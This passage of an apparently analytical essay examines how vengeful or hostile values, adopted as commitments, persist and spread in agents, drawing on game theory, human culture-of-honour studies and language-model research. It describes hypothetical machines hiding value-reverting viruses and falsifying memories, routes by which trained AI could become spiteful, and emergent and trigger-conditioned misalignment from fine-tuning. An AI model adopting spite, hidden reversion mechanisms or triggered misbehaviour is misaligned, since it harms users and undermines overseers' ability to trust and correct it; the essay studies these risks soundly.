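| Alliance, as first expected | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuse the third machine and fight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
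| Adopt the third machine's values | 0 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 120 |

The machine joins the alliance because this raises its prospects from 30 to 50 by U1. When the third machine arrives, the first machine judges by U2, under which giving in is worth 60 and fighting is worth 40. By U1, giving in takes it from 40 to 0, which is worse than if it had never had an ally. Both calculations were correct, but the machine failed to allow for making the later choice with different values.

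A taste for revenge can lead Alice to the same result. Suppose she has property worth 40, and a gang has robbed her despite her reputation. She can't reach them. Erin, who hates everyone in the gang's home town, offers Alice weapons that could do the gang 200 of harm. In return, Erin wants all of Alice's property and wants Alice to share her hatred of the town. By U2, refusing is worth 40 and accepting is worth 0.3 × 200 = 60, so Alice accepts. By U1, she has gone from 40 to 0. She also now wants to hurt townspeople who never robbed her. The scope condition did not prevent this because U2 gave their suffering no weight, positive or negative.

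The penalty form is much safer here. With μ at 5, avenging a theft is worth 5 to Alice however much harm she does, so she would never give up 40 for it. In the reward form, the more harm she could do, the more she would sacrifice to do it.

### Giving earlier values a veto

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip machine should have protected itself when it made the first change. Along with its concern for thumbtacks, it could have added an enormous dislike of any later change that would leave it worse off according to U1. If it did this every time it changed, each new change would have to be acceptable to all its earlier utility functions. It would then have refused the third machine's values, and Alice would have refused Erin's offer.

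Such a clause makes the agent less flexible. Suppose the third machine had instead offered an outcome with 39 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. By U2 this is worth 119.5, far more than the 40 from fighting, but by U1 it is one paperclip worse. The clause makes the machine go to war and forgo 160 thumbtacks to gain one paperclip. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine might also limit how many such restrictions its future self can add, since further restrictions could hinder U1.

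The clause can also preserve hostility. Suppose Alice later comes to care so much about honouring contracts that she wants to drop her taste for revenge and reassure her partners. U2 is now one of her earlier utility functions, so she may make the change only if it is acceptable by U2 as well as by U1. If she would lose more in expected revenge than she would gain in trade, the clause forbids the change.

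Other people may trust Alice less because of the clause. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine that changes its values to gain trust will gain less if its earlier values make the new ones easier to change. A thumbtack maximiser has little reason to rely on a partner's fondness for thumbtacks if the next change could erase it. For Alice, the effect depends on what the clause allows. After a theft, deleting her taste for revenge is worth 4 to her by U1 and −2 by U2. If the clause lets her use U1 only to block changes, she keeps the taste and retaliates. If it lets her use U1 to make a change, she deletes the taste as soon as Bob has taken the 10, and Bob can foresee this.

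Even a clause that works as intended protects only what Alice used to value. It would not stop her from extending her revenge to people who shelter thieves if this saved her enough property. If U1 gives no weight to bystanders, requiring changes to be acceptable under U1 does not protect them.

### Hidden ways back

Alice would do best by U1 if she convinced Bob that she had become vengeful and then turned back into her old self as soon as anyone robbed her, avoiding the loss of 4 from taking revenge. A hidden virus like the one Miller and colleagues describe would change her back.

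In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, a machine that has come to care about people wonders whether its earlier self planted a virus to turn it back into a paperclip maximiser. It does not remember doing so, but its earlier self might have falsified its memory. It spends considerable computing power searching for the virus. It even considers destroying itself to avoid changing back, and decides against it only because the risk is too low. Miller and colleagues predict that many kinds of agent would take precautions like these, and count the resources required as a reason not to change one's values in the first place.

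How much effort an agent should put into finding a mechanism that would revert its values depends on how much it would lose by reverting. The machine in the story would lose nearly everything it cares about. Suppose Alice thinks there is a one in ten chance that she carries such a mechanism and a one in ten chance of an accidental theft. She would lose 2 by U2 if she reverted after a theft, so finding the mechanism is worth only about 0.02 to her. Her search becomes worthwhile if Bob also suspects that she carries one. He steals if he thinks it more likely than not that she will revert before she retaliates, so evidence that she carries no such mechanism could be worth up to 10 to her.

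### Yudkowsky's objection to surrogate goals

A value can also fail because the agent would prefer not to have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* to what Baumann later called a surrogate goal. Yudkowsky was concerned that an AI given a full description of human values, V, would also contain a description of the worst possible outcome. An extortionist could use that description, and an error that reversed the sign of the AI's goals would make the AI pursue that outcome. One apparent remedy is to give the AI the values U = V + W, where W ranks the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to make the paper, and a reversed AI would fill the universe with such papers, which Yudkowsky considers no worse than filling it with ordinary paperclips.

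Yudkowsky argues that this remedy would not work because U is not reflectively consistent. The AI would see that only its own concern about the paper was likely to bring the paper into existence, so it would leave W out of its successor's utility function.

The same reasoning applies to Alice and her platinum sphere. Suppose she values a sphere at −100 and her own death at −90, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone carries out a threat against whichever she minds more. If she keeps the surrogate goal, the threat has an expected value of −1 a year. If she deletes it, people will threaten her life again, and the expected value is −0.9. She gains more by switching to a new surrogate, such as a copper cube. She doesn't currently mind copper cubes, so by her present values the threat would have an expected value of 0.

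Baumann accepts that the modified agent may want either to remove the surrogate goal or to adopt another. Adopting another would not harm Alice's original goals if everyone kept track of the changes. But after her third or fourth surrogate goal, a threatener might no longer know which one she had and go back to threatening her life.

He proposes that the agent commit itself not to change its utility function again, for instance by valuing the modified function for its own sake. He is not sure this is satisfactory but doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. He adds that an agent that followed a good policy without changing its values would avoid the problem. In the example, Alice gains at most 1 a year by switching, so she would keep the sphere if she valued keeping her utility function at more than that.

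However, Baumann notes that it is unclear how to implement such a commitment. Preventing all further changes could also be a mistake if the agent later discovers a good reason for one. Everitt and colleagues decided against a utility function that punishes all self-modification because some changes are useful, such as those that let the agent compute faster, and it may be hard to allow only these. If Alice locked in a taste for revenge this way, she could not correct a scope condition that turned out to cover baristas.

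Yudkowsky suggests another remedy, which he calls a patch to the patch. W could refer to something that people do not otherwise care about but that would happen at least once without any threat. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a platinum sphere will form naturally unless Alice prevents it. If she deleted her concern about spheres, her successor would let one form, which is worth −5 by her present values, so she keeps the concern. Having to prevent spheres interferes somewhat with her ordinary life, so Yudkowsky would set the weight on W so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing them.

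A taste for revenge does not have this instability. Alice's concern about spheres leads people to threaten her with spheres, so by her new values she wants to get rid of it. Her taste for revenge makes people less likely to rob her, so she wants to keep it. Preserving the harmless value therefore requires extra safeguards to stop her from removing it, while the hostile one mostly lasts without them.

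### What survives mistakes

Most of these arguments assume that Alice always picks the best action by her values and passes those values on exactly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes the assumptions behind the theorem on realistic agents. It still assumes that the world does not react to self-modification, so its results do not cover strategic changes either.

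In their model, an agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by a factor γ. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, then in the worst case its loss from step *t* onward is the smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1−γ), where 1/(1−γ) is the most it could gain from then on. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this loss starts at 0.01 and reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss can grow this large because the agent gives the distant future little weight. At step 1, a change that will ruin everything from step 67 onward counts as a loss of less than 0.01, which is within the allowed error.

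Errors in the utility function, by contrast, cause a loss that does not grow. If the agent optimises perfectly but its function is off by up to ε at each step, the worst-case loss is 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. The agent protects its slightly wrong values as carefully as it would have protected the right ones. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that not every agent that optimises imperfectly would deteriorate so badly.

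Their result for wrong values covers an error the agent starts with, not a new error each time it copies itself. Suppose each copy changes Alice's λ by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 25 copies, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing corrects the errors, λ will have fallen from 0.3 to below 0.2, too low to deter Bob, in about one line of descent in six. Those descendants have a reason to raise λ again, since Bob will rob them. A descendant at 0.5 has no similar reason to lower it, because by its own values 0.5 is right. Copying errors that are equally likely in either direction would therefore tend to leave Alice's descendants more vengeful. Restoring the original value from a protected record at every copy would prevent this.

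A protected record does not help if the meaning of its words changes. Miller and colleagues mention a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of souls in heaven, and which then discovers that heaven does not exist. Alice may have a similar problem with "taken from me". When she owned one house, the phrase meant theft. If she comes to own shares in a thousand companies, it might include every competitor who wins a customer from one of them. She has not edited her utility function, so neither goal-content integrity nor a clause protecting earlier values would apply.

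### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Experiments with language models give some idea of how values fare under imperfect editing, though none described here involved threats or revenge. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Across 54 runs that began with an empty prompt, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing as core values. They persisted even in a GPT-4o run of 101 versions, although about 30 per cent of the distinct words in a typical GPT-4o prompt were new with each rewrite.

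Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. The result is also less reassuring for a scope condition than for a broad value, because a theme such as honesty can survive constant rewording, while a scope condition may depend on a single phrase such as "only towards someone who has carried out a threat". If a model rewrote a prompt about revenge in the same way, it might drop the qualification while keeping the theme. The risk would be lower for models that soon stop editing, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which rejected about 72 per cent of its own drafts and declared itself finished in every run, usually within three versions.

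In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values, such as openness to change or conservation. In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every session, and different values led to different programs and scores. When the agents could revise the statements, the values that had performed best did worse and those that had performed worst did better. This suggests that values supplied from outside have a less distinctive effect once an agent can edit them, although similar scores do not prove that the values became alike.

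Whether an added value lasts may depend on what else the model values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with strongly held values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Violations of instructions tended to increase as a task went on. If this holds for hostile values, a model with decent values would be more likely to drop a desire for revenge than to extend it, and a model that was already hostile might do the opposite.

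Further training by developers won't necessarily remove an unwanted value. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on data about which of two answers is preferred, with three common methods and two popular datasets, barely changed the stances models had acquired in earlier fine-tuning. To remove a vengeful disposition, developers would probably need data aimed at it.

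## Human vengefulness as a deterrent and how far it spreads

Nearly everyone has some taste for revenge, so human behaviour offers evidence of how such a value affects an agent's other choices. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a preference for punishing some kinds of perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous in humans, but a general preference for inflicting great harm on others is rare. If vengefulness usually grew into generalized spite, both would be common. The Center adds that a preference for inflicting great harm on members of other groups is more widespread than general spite and seems to have played a large role in genocides and war crimes. Such hatred could also come from competition between groups, but it shows that human hostility can reach well beyond individual wrongdoers without extending to everyone.

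### Anger as a commitment

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions act as commitments. Collins (2012), summarising the argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that anger makes people punish a cheat even when a dispassionate calculation would favour letting him go. Anger therefore plays the same role as Alice's added value in the base game.

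Guilt can support promises in the same way. An article in Prospect retells Schelling's puzzle about a kidnapper who would free his victim if he could trust her not to go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her, because once she is free she will have no reason to keep her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that he could ruin her if she reported him, but most victims have committed no such crime. If the kidnapper could see that she would feel awful about breaking her word, he might trust her promise.

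Anger deters only if people would act on it even when retaliating no longer helps them. A 1989 review in The New York Review of Books quotes Frank on nuclear deterrence. A country that has suffered a first strike is in the same position as a theft victim, except that retaliating would also make the destruction of the world more likely. The review applies the same reasoning to ordinary punishment, which almost always costs society more than the offence did. It argues that vengeful urges benefit people because they stop them from asking what good a punishment does once the crime has happened.

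This doesn't explain why evolution produced anger rather than better foresight. According to Collins, Frank argues that people give too much weight to the present, and that evolution offset this bias with emotions instead of removing it. Suppose retaliating against a thief leaves Alice worse off by 4 now but better off by 10 next year, because it protects her reputation. If she counts next year's gains at 30 per cent of their value, she sees a benefit of only 3 and lets the thief go. If anger made retaliating worth 2 more to her, she would retaliate and be better off overall.

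Anger worth 2 to Alice would hardly spread, because it is too weak to make her give up 4 when retaliation brings no later benefit. But to deter Bob even when she gains nothing later by punishing him, her anger must be worth more than 4 to her, and then it will also make her retaliate when nobody can be deterred. How people behave in those cases is therefore evidence of whether human anger only adds to the later benefits of retaliating or can deter without them.

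*The New York Review of Books* criticizes Frank for shifting between two claims, that people care about less selfish things than economists suppose, and that emotional people end up materially better off. Only the second explains anger as a commitment. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower* develops a theory of anger for games in which one player moves first and the other observes and reacts. Angry players may give up material gains to punish others. If the game is played only once, that willingness can benefit the follower only if the leader takes it into account before choosing.

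### Anger and expectations

*Credible Threats* (2025) points out that earlier formal work on threats assumed the threatener could commit to them. It bases credibility on anger and frustration instead. In its theory, whether something is a threat depends partly on the beliefs of the player who could punish.

Whether a victim retaliates can depend on how likely she thought the theft was. Suppose each unit that a theft leaves Alice below what she expected to have adds 0.03 to the weight she puts on Bob's losses, and she needs a weight of 0.2 to retaliate. If she expected to keep everything, losing 10 gives her a weight of 0.3, so she retaliates. If she thought there was an even chance of a theft, she expected to lose 5 on average, so the shortfall is only 5, her weight is 0.15, and she doesn't retaliate. She retaliates only if she had put the chance of theft below one in three.

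This kind of anger is limited to cases where people are treated worse than they expect. They don't get angry at a barista for charging for a latte, because they don't expect it to be free. But this anger shares a weakness with any definition of a threat that depends on the expected course of events. If Bob steals from Alice so often that she expects it, she no longer gets angry enough to deter him, so he keeps stealing.

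### Telling real anger from a bluff

Frank's theory also depends on anger being hard to fake. He argues that signs of emotion such as blushing are useful to others because they are hard to suppress. If anyone could easily fake these signs, observers would stop relying on them and faking them would bring no benefit.

Some bluffing can survive even so. Suppose everyone Bob meets looks ready to retaliate, and 90 per cent of them would. Robbing one would lose him 8 on average, so he leaves them alone. He could check each person and rob only the bluffers, but he would gain an average of just 1 per person checked, so he won't bother if the effort outweighs that. If 40 per cent were bluffers, he would gain an average of 4. Bluffers therefore do best when they are rare. Collins reports that Frank found a similar mix among honest people and cheats. When everyone is honest, nobody looks out for cheats,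 so cheats thrive. When nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people make a great effort to find one another and gain by trading together.

Collins doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank's argument requires, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because others find them out and remember, reputation may matter more than facial expressions. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports experiments in which subjects predicted one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, yet selfish subjects still earned more than those who cooperated when they expected others to. This shows that an honest disposition can lose even when observers can partly recognise it, though the experiments tested cooperation, and revenge may differ.

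*Emotions as strategic signals* questions the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that he must be endorsing a version of "constrained maximization" and that critics have refuted this idea. Constrained maximization is the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that a rational agent may keep to a cooperative policy even when it would gain more by breaking it. The criticism seems less damaging for anger than for promises kept by reason alone. When Alice retaliates in anger, she is doing what she most wants to do at that moment, so nobody has to show that it is rational for her to act against her preferences.

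### Kavka on corrupting oneself

Frank's theory concerns people who already get angry. The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what someone should do if they need a vengeful disposition but lack one. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) imagines a defender who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by really intending to retaliate in a way that would hurt innocent people. The intention would very likely deter the offence, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the offence, or less. But if deterrence failed, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's main example is a country facing a nuclear rival. He expects such cases to be rare because bluffing will usually be a promising alternative.

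Kavka argues that it would be right for the defender to form the intention but wrong to act on it. The usual view is that intending a wrong is itself wrong. This makes sense for most intentions, because their only important effects come from the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which the defender would act on it. The thesis *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* traces Kavka's more troubling conclusions to his rejection of the usual view.

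A rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to, and pledging to retaliate doesn't change those reasons. A vengeful person can form it, because she wants to punish such offences however much that harms others. The good defender would therefore have to make herself worse to do the right thing, and Kavka concludes that it could be morally right for her to try to corrupt herself.

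The defender would be handing the decision to someone willing to carry it out, her own future self, much as Schelling's authority leaves punishment to sadists. She can't become willing just by deciding to. She has to start a process that she hopes will change her, such as a programme of re-education, and treat herself as something for outside influences to mould. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. He also mentions a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang and so risks later killing someone on purpose. Neither can choose exactly which habits or values he acquires, nor could a defender who tried to acquire only a willingness to retaliate.

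Even an agent that could edit its values precisely would have to choose which of them to corrupt. In the base game, retaliation harms only Bob. Suppose it also injures bystanders, and Alice counts their injuries as a loss of 50. She now loses 54 in total by retaliating, so she will do it only if her weight on Bob's losses is above 2.7. With a weight of 2.8, she will be 42 ahead after any ordinary theft that she can avenge without hurting bystanders, so she will hope to be robbed. Alternatively, she can keep the weight at 0.3 and care less about bystanders. Her concern for them then has to fall below 4 per cent of its former strength, which will affect how she drives, what she sells and whom she helps. To avoid both effects, she would have to add an exception to her values so that she ignored bystanders only when retaliating.

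One objection is that the defender should bluff instead, because attempts at self-corruption will usually fail. Kavka replies that she can bluff while she tries to change, and keep bluffing if she fails. He also considers someone who already has the vengeful intention. The same argument implies that it could be wrong for that person to reform, because reform would remove the deterrent.

Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity makes no sense, since a justified act would preserve it. Kavka answers that people can also lose virtue by starting a process that later makes them less virtuous, and that starting it may be justified. He still finds the conclusion hard to accept. He thinks we are inclined to admire someone who refuses to change, or someone who succeeds in changing, less than someone who sincerely tries and fails.

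### Lewis on vengefulness and loyalty

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfill it. Gauthier held that if the intention is rational, so is the retaliation it leads to. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so a person can consistently approve of one and condemn the other.

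Lewis considers an argument in Gauthier's favour that fits Alice's case closely. People who give themselves an intention presumably have to give themselves a desire that will motivate it, and acting on the intention then satisfies that desire. Lewis allows that this makes retaliation rational, but only in a minimal sense. If the new desire doesn't fit with the person's other desires, retaliating satisfies it without serving the person's desires as a whole.

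Lewis then considers an officer in a missile field who is ready to take useless revenge for his country. He would not despise the officer just for being vengeful. He doubts that a man could be said to love his country if he weren't at all disposed to make its enemies his own, or that they would be his enemies if he had no disposition to harm them. Even if love of country and vengefulness can be separated in theory, he thinks they come together psychologically in people like us, and he calls them a "package deal".

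Lewis does not excuse revenge on the wrong people. A nuclear strike on the Soviet Union would mostly have killed people who obeyed its rulers out of fear, and he regards them as fellow victims. He thinks this willingness to harm the innocent can be separated from loyalty, so one can condemn it and still value the rest of the person. The officer does right but would do wrong if he retaliated, and Lewis leaves any single verdict on his character to believers in a last judgment.

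Kavka and Lewis therefore disagree less than they seem to. The retaliation in Kavka's cases harms innocent people by definition, so his defender needs a disposition that Lewis also calls evil. When Alice takes revenge only on Bob, Lewis's milder judgment applies. They differ more about how a person becomes vengeful. Lewis calls self-corruption artificial. He thinks it more likely that people who are already partly vengeful slack off in improving themselves, so good and evil are mixed in them all along.

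Lewis's package deal gives a reason to doubt that vengefulness stays confined to bargaining, though he doesn't present it that way. If vengefulness and loyalty come together, a loyal person will want revenge for wrongs done to others in her group. She may also hold more people responsible for those wrongs. Lewis says that revenge on the people of a popular democracy would be mostly on target, except for the infants, because most citizens accept some responsibility for what their government does. Human vengefulness can spread in these ways and remain just as conditional on a wrong.

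Some evidence Frank used also suggests that resentment comes with other traits. *The New York Review of Books* describes an experiment at Yale that used the ultimatum game, in which a responder can punish an unfair offer by giving up her own share. Students of commerce and economics were more likely than others to make unfair offers and slower to reject them, so the group that punished unfairness less was also less fair to others. Frank considered whether these students had treated the game as an economics puzzle, but preferred the explanation that economics attracts a distinct type of person. Either way, the experiment compared groups of students who differed in many ways, so it can't show that removing someone's resentment would make them less fair.

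Lewis also denies that actual nuclear deterrence has this structure. After an attack, a commander would not know what had survived or whether a counterattack might still protect it, so he could never know that revenge was the only reason left to strike back. Lewis thinks an intention to counterattack only if it was right would deter an enemy well enough. He adds that the enemy can't be sure an angry country wouldn't do worse than it had planned. If people are known to lose their tempers, their anger can deter others without anyone having corrupted himself.

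### Approval of violence in the American South

Cultures of honour test how far vengefulness extends in ordinary life. The usual explanation for these cultures resembles the base game. A thief can drive off a herd in one night, so where the law is weak, a herder has to protect his animals by being known to retaliate. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett used this idea to explain high rates of violence in the American South, where many early white settlers came from herding regions of Britain and Ireland.

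*Self-Protection and the Culture of Honor* (1994) used attitude surveys to test whether Southerners approved of violence in general or only for particular purposes. Southerners endorsed violence in general no more than other Americans did, but they were more likely to approve of it for self-protection, in answer to an insult and in bringing up children. If a disposition that deters threats always spread to approval of violence in general, the general questions should have shown a difference too.

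But vengefulness already extended well beyond theft. An insult takes nothing from a herder, but punishing it makes sense if others use his reaction to judge how he would respond to a robbery, as Bob did when he watched how Alice responded to someone who pushed ahead of her in a queue. Approval of physical discipline affects children who haven't threatened anyone. If the discipline teaches them to stand up for themselves, it also helps pass on the vengeful disposition.

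The study supports the view that the value stays confined to a recognisable set of situations, though not to the one that may have made it useful. But surveys measure what people say they approve of, and the same man may act differently when drunk or humiliated. The South also differs from the rest of the country in its history, religion and income, so a regional difference does not by itself show that herding was the cause.

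### Herders' descendants and the street code

*Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, by Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and colleagues, tests the herding explanation across the world. It combines records of how ethnic groups traditionally lived with conflict data and international surveys. Groups whose ancestors depended more on herding have more frequent and more severe conflicts today, and their members say they are more willing to take revenge.

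Many descendants of herders no longer keep animals, so their vengefulness seems to outlast the conditions that made it useful. This is stronger evidence that the disposition persists than that it spreads to new situations. The survey answers concern revenge for unjust treatment, and a person can inherit a strong wish for such revenge without becoming vengeful about anything else. The conflict data show harm on a larger scale, but conflicts between groups may also have other causes, such as disputed land or a weak state. Groups that took up herding may also have differed from their neighbours from the start in ways that still matter.

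A value that persists can harm the people who hold it if it no longer protects them. In *Code of the Street* (1999), the sociologist Elijah Anderson described a similar code in poor neighbourhoods of Philadelphia. Young people there expect little help from the police, and come to believe that a reputation for answering disrespect with violence will keep others from attacking them. Stewart, Schreck and Simons (2006) tested whether adopting the code protects them. They followed several hundred African American adolescents over time and compared how far each had adopted the code with how often they later became victims of violence. Those who had adopted it more fully were victimised more often, even after accounting for the danger of their neighbourhoods.

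The code may still deter some people. Suppose a reputation for fighting back cuts the robberies a boy suffers from four a year to one, but brings him five fights with boys who want to test him. The reputation has prevented three robberies, but he is now attacked six times a year instead of four. The boys who adopt the code may also be those who already expect trouble. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but can't remove it, because researchers may miss some of the signs that lead a boy to expect danger.

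One reason a code of this kind might fail is how people react to punishment. In experiments reported in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, Hopfensitz and Reuben found that anger moves people to punish those who don't contribute to a group, but also moves the punished to retaliate. Punishment deterred effectively only when the people punished also felt emotions such as guilt, which reduced their desire to retaliate. A boy who thinks he was right to defend his honour will feel little guilt when someone punishes him for it. In the base game, if Bob answers Alice's retaliation by making her lose another 6, she loses 10 by retaliating instead of 4, and the weight she needs rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

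### Whether revenge tracks deterrence

In *Cognitive Systems for Revenge and Forgiveness* (2013), Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argue that humans evolved a mental system for revenge because revenge deters, by lowering what the offender and onlookers expect to gain from exploiting the avenger. But revenge can also destroy a useful relationship, so they propose a second system that produces forgiveness. On this account, how people respond to a wrong should depend on how likely the offender is to repeat it and how valuable the offender is likely to be to them in future.

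If this is right, human vengefulness has limits that Alice's simple weight on Bob's losses lacks. With a weight of 0.3, revenge in the base game leaves her 2 better off than doing nothing. If she could also forgive, and expected to gain more than 2 from dealing with Bob in future, she would not take revenge. Forgiving him protects her trade but weakens her deterrent against the people she deals with most, because a partner who knows how much she values him can steal from her with little risk.

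People don't seem to consider deterrence consciously when they take revenge, and they may do so in ways that make no sense as deterrence, according to a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Frank's theory predicts the first finding, because anger that people switched on only when it was useful would not commit them to anything. Only the second finding suggests that revenge has gone beyond its original purpose, though the Center notes that people may have become vengeful for reasons other than deterrence.

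*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports experiments designed to separate anger from its usual effects. The experiments used an "impunity game", a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects an offer loses his own share but the proposer keeps his. In the private version, the proposer also doesn't learn of the rejection.

| Game | Does rejection cost the proposer anything? | Does the proposer learn of it? | Unfair offers rejected |
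|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Yes | Yes | 60–70% |
| Impunity | No | Yes | 30–40% |
| Private impunity | No | No | About the same as in the impunity game |

Even when a rejection is private and can't punish or warn the proposer, people still reject offers about half as often as they do in the ordinary ultimatum game. This supports Frank's claim that emotion can hold people to a response that hurts them when they have nothing to gain by it. These private rejections are also spillover, since a response that deters unfair offers in the ordinary game persists where it can't deter anyone.

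The results also suggest what kind of value motivates rejection. A taste for harming wrongdoers would give a responder no reason to reject in the impunity game, because rejection doesn't harm the proposer. A dislike of inequality would give her a reason to accept, since rejecting leaves her further behind. Something closer to an aversion to giving in would better explain these rejections. But people reject far less often when doing so doesn't hurt the proposer, so many are sensitive to whether they can punish, as would be expected if they wanted revenge. The stakes in such experiments are usually small, and someone who gives up a few dollars from pride might not give up a much larger sum.

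People also seem to be wrong about how revenge will make them feel. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had participants play a group game in which one player urged the rest to cooperate and then took advantage of them. Some participants could punish him. People expected punishing him to make them feel better, but those who did it felt worse than those who couldn't, apparently because they kept thinking about him.

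Alice can deter Bob even if revenge wouldn't satisfy her, because he cares whether she will retaliate, and she will if she expects to enjoy it. If she then doesn't enjoy it, revenge is a loss even by her new values. Continued brooding is another kind of spillover, because it takes up time and attention long after the retaliation. The experiment was a game with a stranger, so it may understate the satisfaction of stopping someone who is a continuing danger.

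### How far people resemble an agent that edits itself

Most people never chose to be vengeful. They inherited a capacity for anger and learned from parents and neighbours when to act on it. When someone takes revenge that serves no deterrent purpose, it is spillover, but it is not clearly value drift, because there are usually no earlier intentions to compare it with. Kavka's youth who joins a gang is closer to Alice's situation, since he had other values when he joined. Studies that followed people like him from before they decided to change would be more informative about her than comparisons between regions or ethnic groups.

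People also can't directly edit the conditions under which they feel vengeful. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2006) make a similar point about using negative emotions to control one's own behaviour. They call this method crude because it is hard to attach such emotions only to illegitimate activities, and say it can leave people with a kind of neurotic attitude. Alice, by contrast, could write an exception for legitimate activities directly into her utility function. Human difficulty with exceptions is therefore weak evidence about an agent like her, though it may be more relevant to systems that acquire their dispositions through training.

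However, people have restraints that Alice would not get by adding a single term. Guilt can stop someone from hitting back after a deserved punishment, and valuing a friendship can lead someone to forgive. The surveys of Southerners and the rarity of generalized spite are evidence about people who have these feelings as well as vengeful ones, so they don't show how much of the confinement comes from limits in the desire for revenge itself. An agent with the same desire and no concern for anyone else might keep exactly to its scope condition and still do far more harm within it.

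## Whether hostile traits trained into language models stay narrow

Alice's utility function can contain the words "someone who has wronged her", and those words apply to each of her later choices. Developers can't write such a condition directly into a language model. They mostly change its dispositions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on more examples. Each example shows the right response to one case, and how far the model extends the lesson to other cases depends on its own tendencies.

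Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 1,000 conversations in which it harms a user who has threatened it. A model that harms only people who threaten it would fit these examples, but so would one that harms anyone rude, or one that harms everybody. Adding conversations in which the model doesn't harm polite users would rule out the model that harms everybody. To rule out the one that harms rude people, developers would also have to include rude users who make no threats, and the same goes for every other group they want the model to spare. They can't list every group, so whom the model harms always depends partly on how it generalises.

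### Four routes to spite

A model could also become spiteful without anyone intending it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways this might happen.

Spite might survive training because it works as a commitment, as Alice's taste for revenge does in the base game. Other agents comply with more of a spiteful agent's demands, so training strengthens its spite.

Training can also reward spite directly. Suppose a training scheme keeps whichever of two agents ends with the higher score. An agent that gives up 2 points to make its opponent lose 5 gains 3 points relative to that opponent, so the scheme favours spite even if the opponent did nothing wrong and never finds out who did the damage.

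A model trained to imitate people may learn spite from those who often retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. A model may also generalise badly and become spiteful without any of these pressures, or exaggerate the effect of a slight one.

These routes would produce hostile traits that apply in different conditions. The Center expects agents to move towards generalized spite if they train on zero-sum games or on games like Chicken, where aggression by one side makes the other back down. Training agents to punish uncooperative behaviour could instead make them vengeful, wanting to harm those they regard as defectors. Agents that learn by imitation would be hostile in whatever conditions their human demonstrators were, and would copy any habit of disproportionate revenge.

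Even a disposition to punish only defectors might be far too harsh. The Center gives the example of agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If this works, nobody betrays anyone during training, so the punishment never happens and training can't select against its harshness. The harshness would appear only later, when somebody betrayed the system or seemed to. The Center adds that a plain desire to punish may be easier to learn in training than a rule for working out which punishments are useful.

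All four routes are hypotheses. Experiments so far have mostly tested how far a bad trait spreads once developers have deliberately trained it in, rather than the routes themselves.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that it appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a wider set of 48.

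In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone did not explain it. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. As Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, that training caused misalignment only when the trigger was present.

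The trigger determined when the model behaved abnormally, but it didn't limit that behavior to writing insecure code.

### A condition that holds while the behaviour spreads

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in models that pass ordinary tests. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 per cent of the time when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

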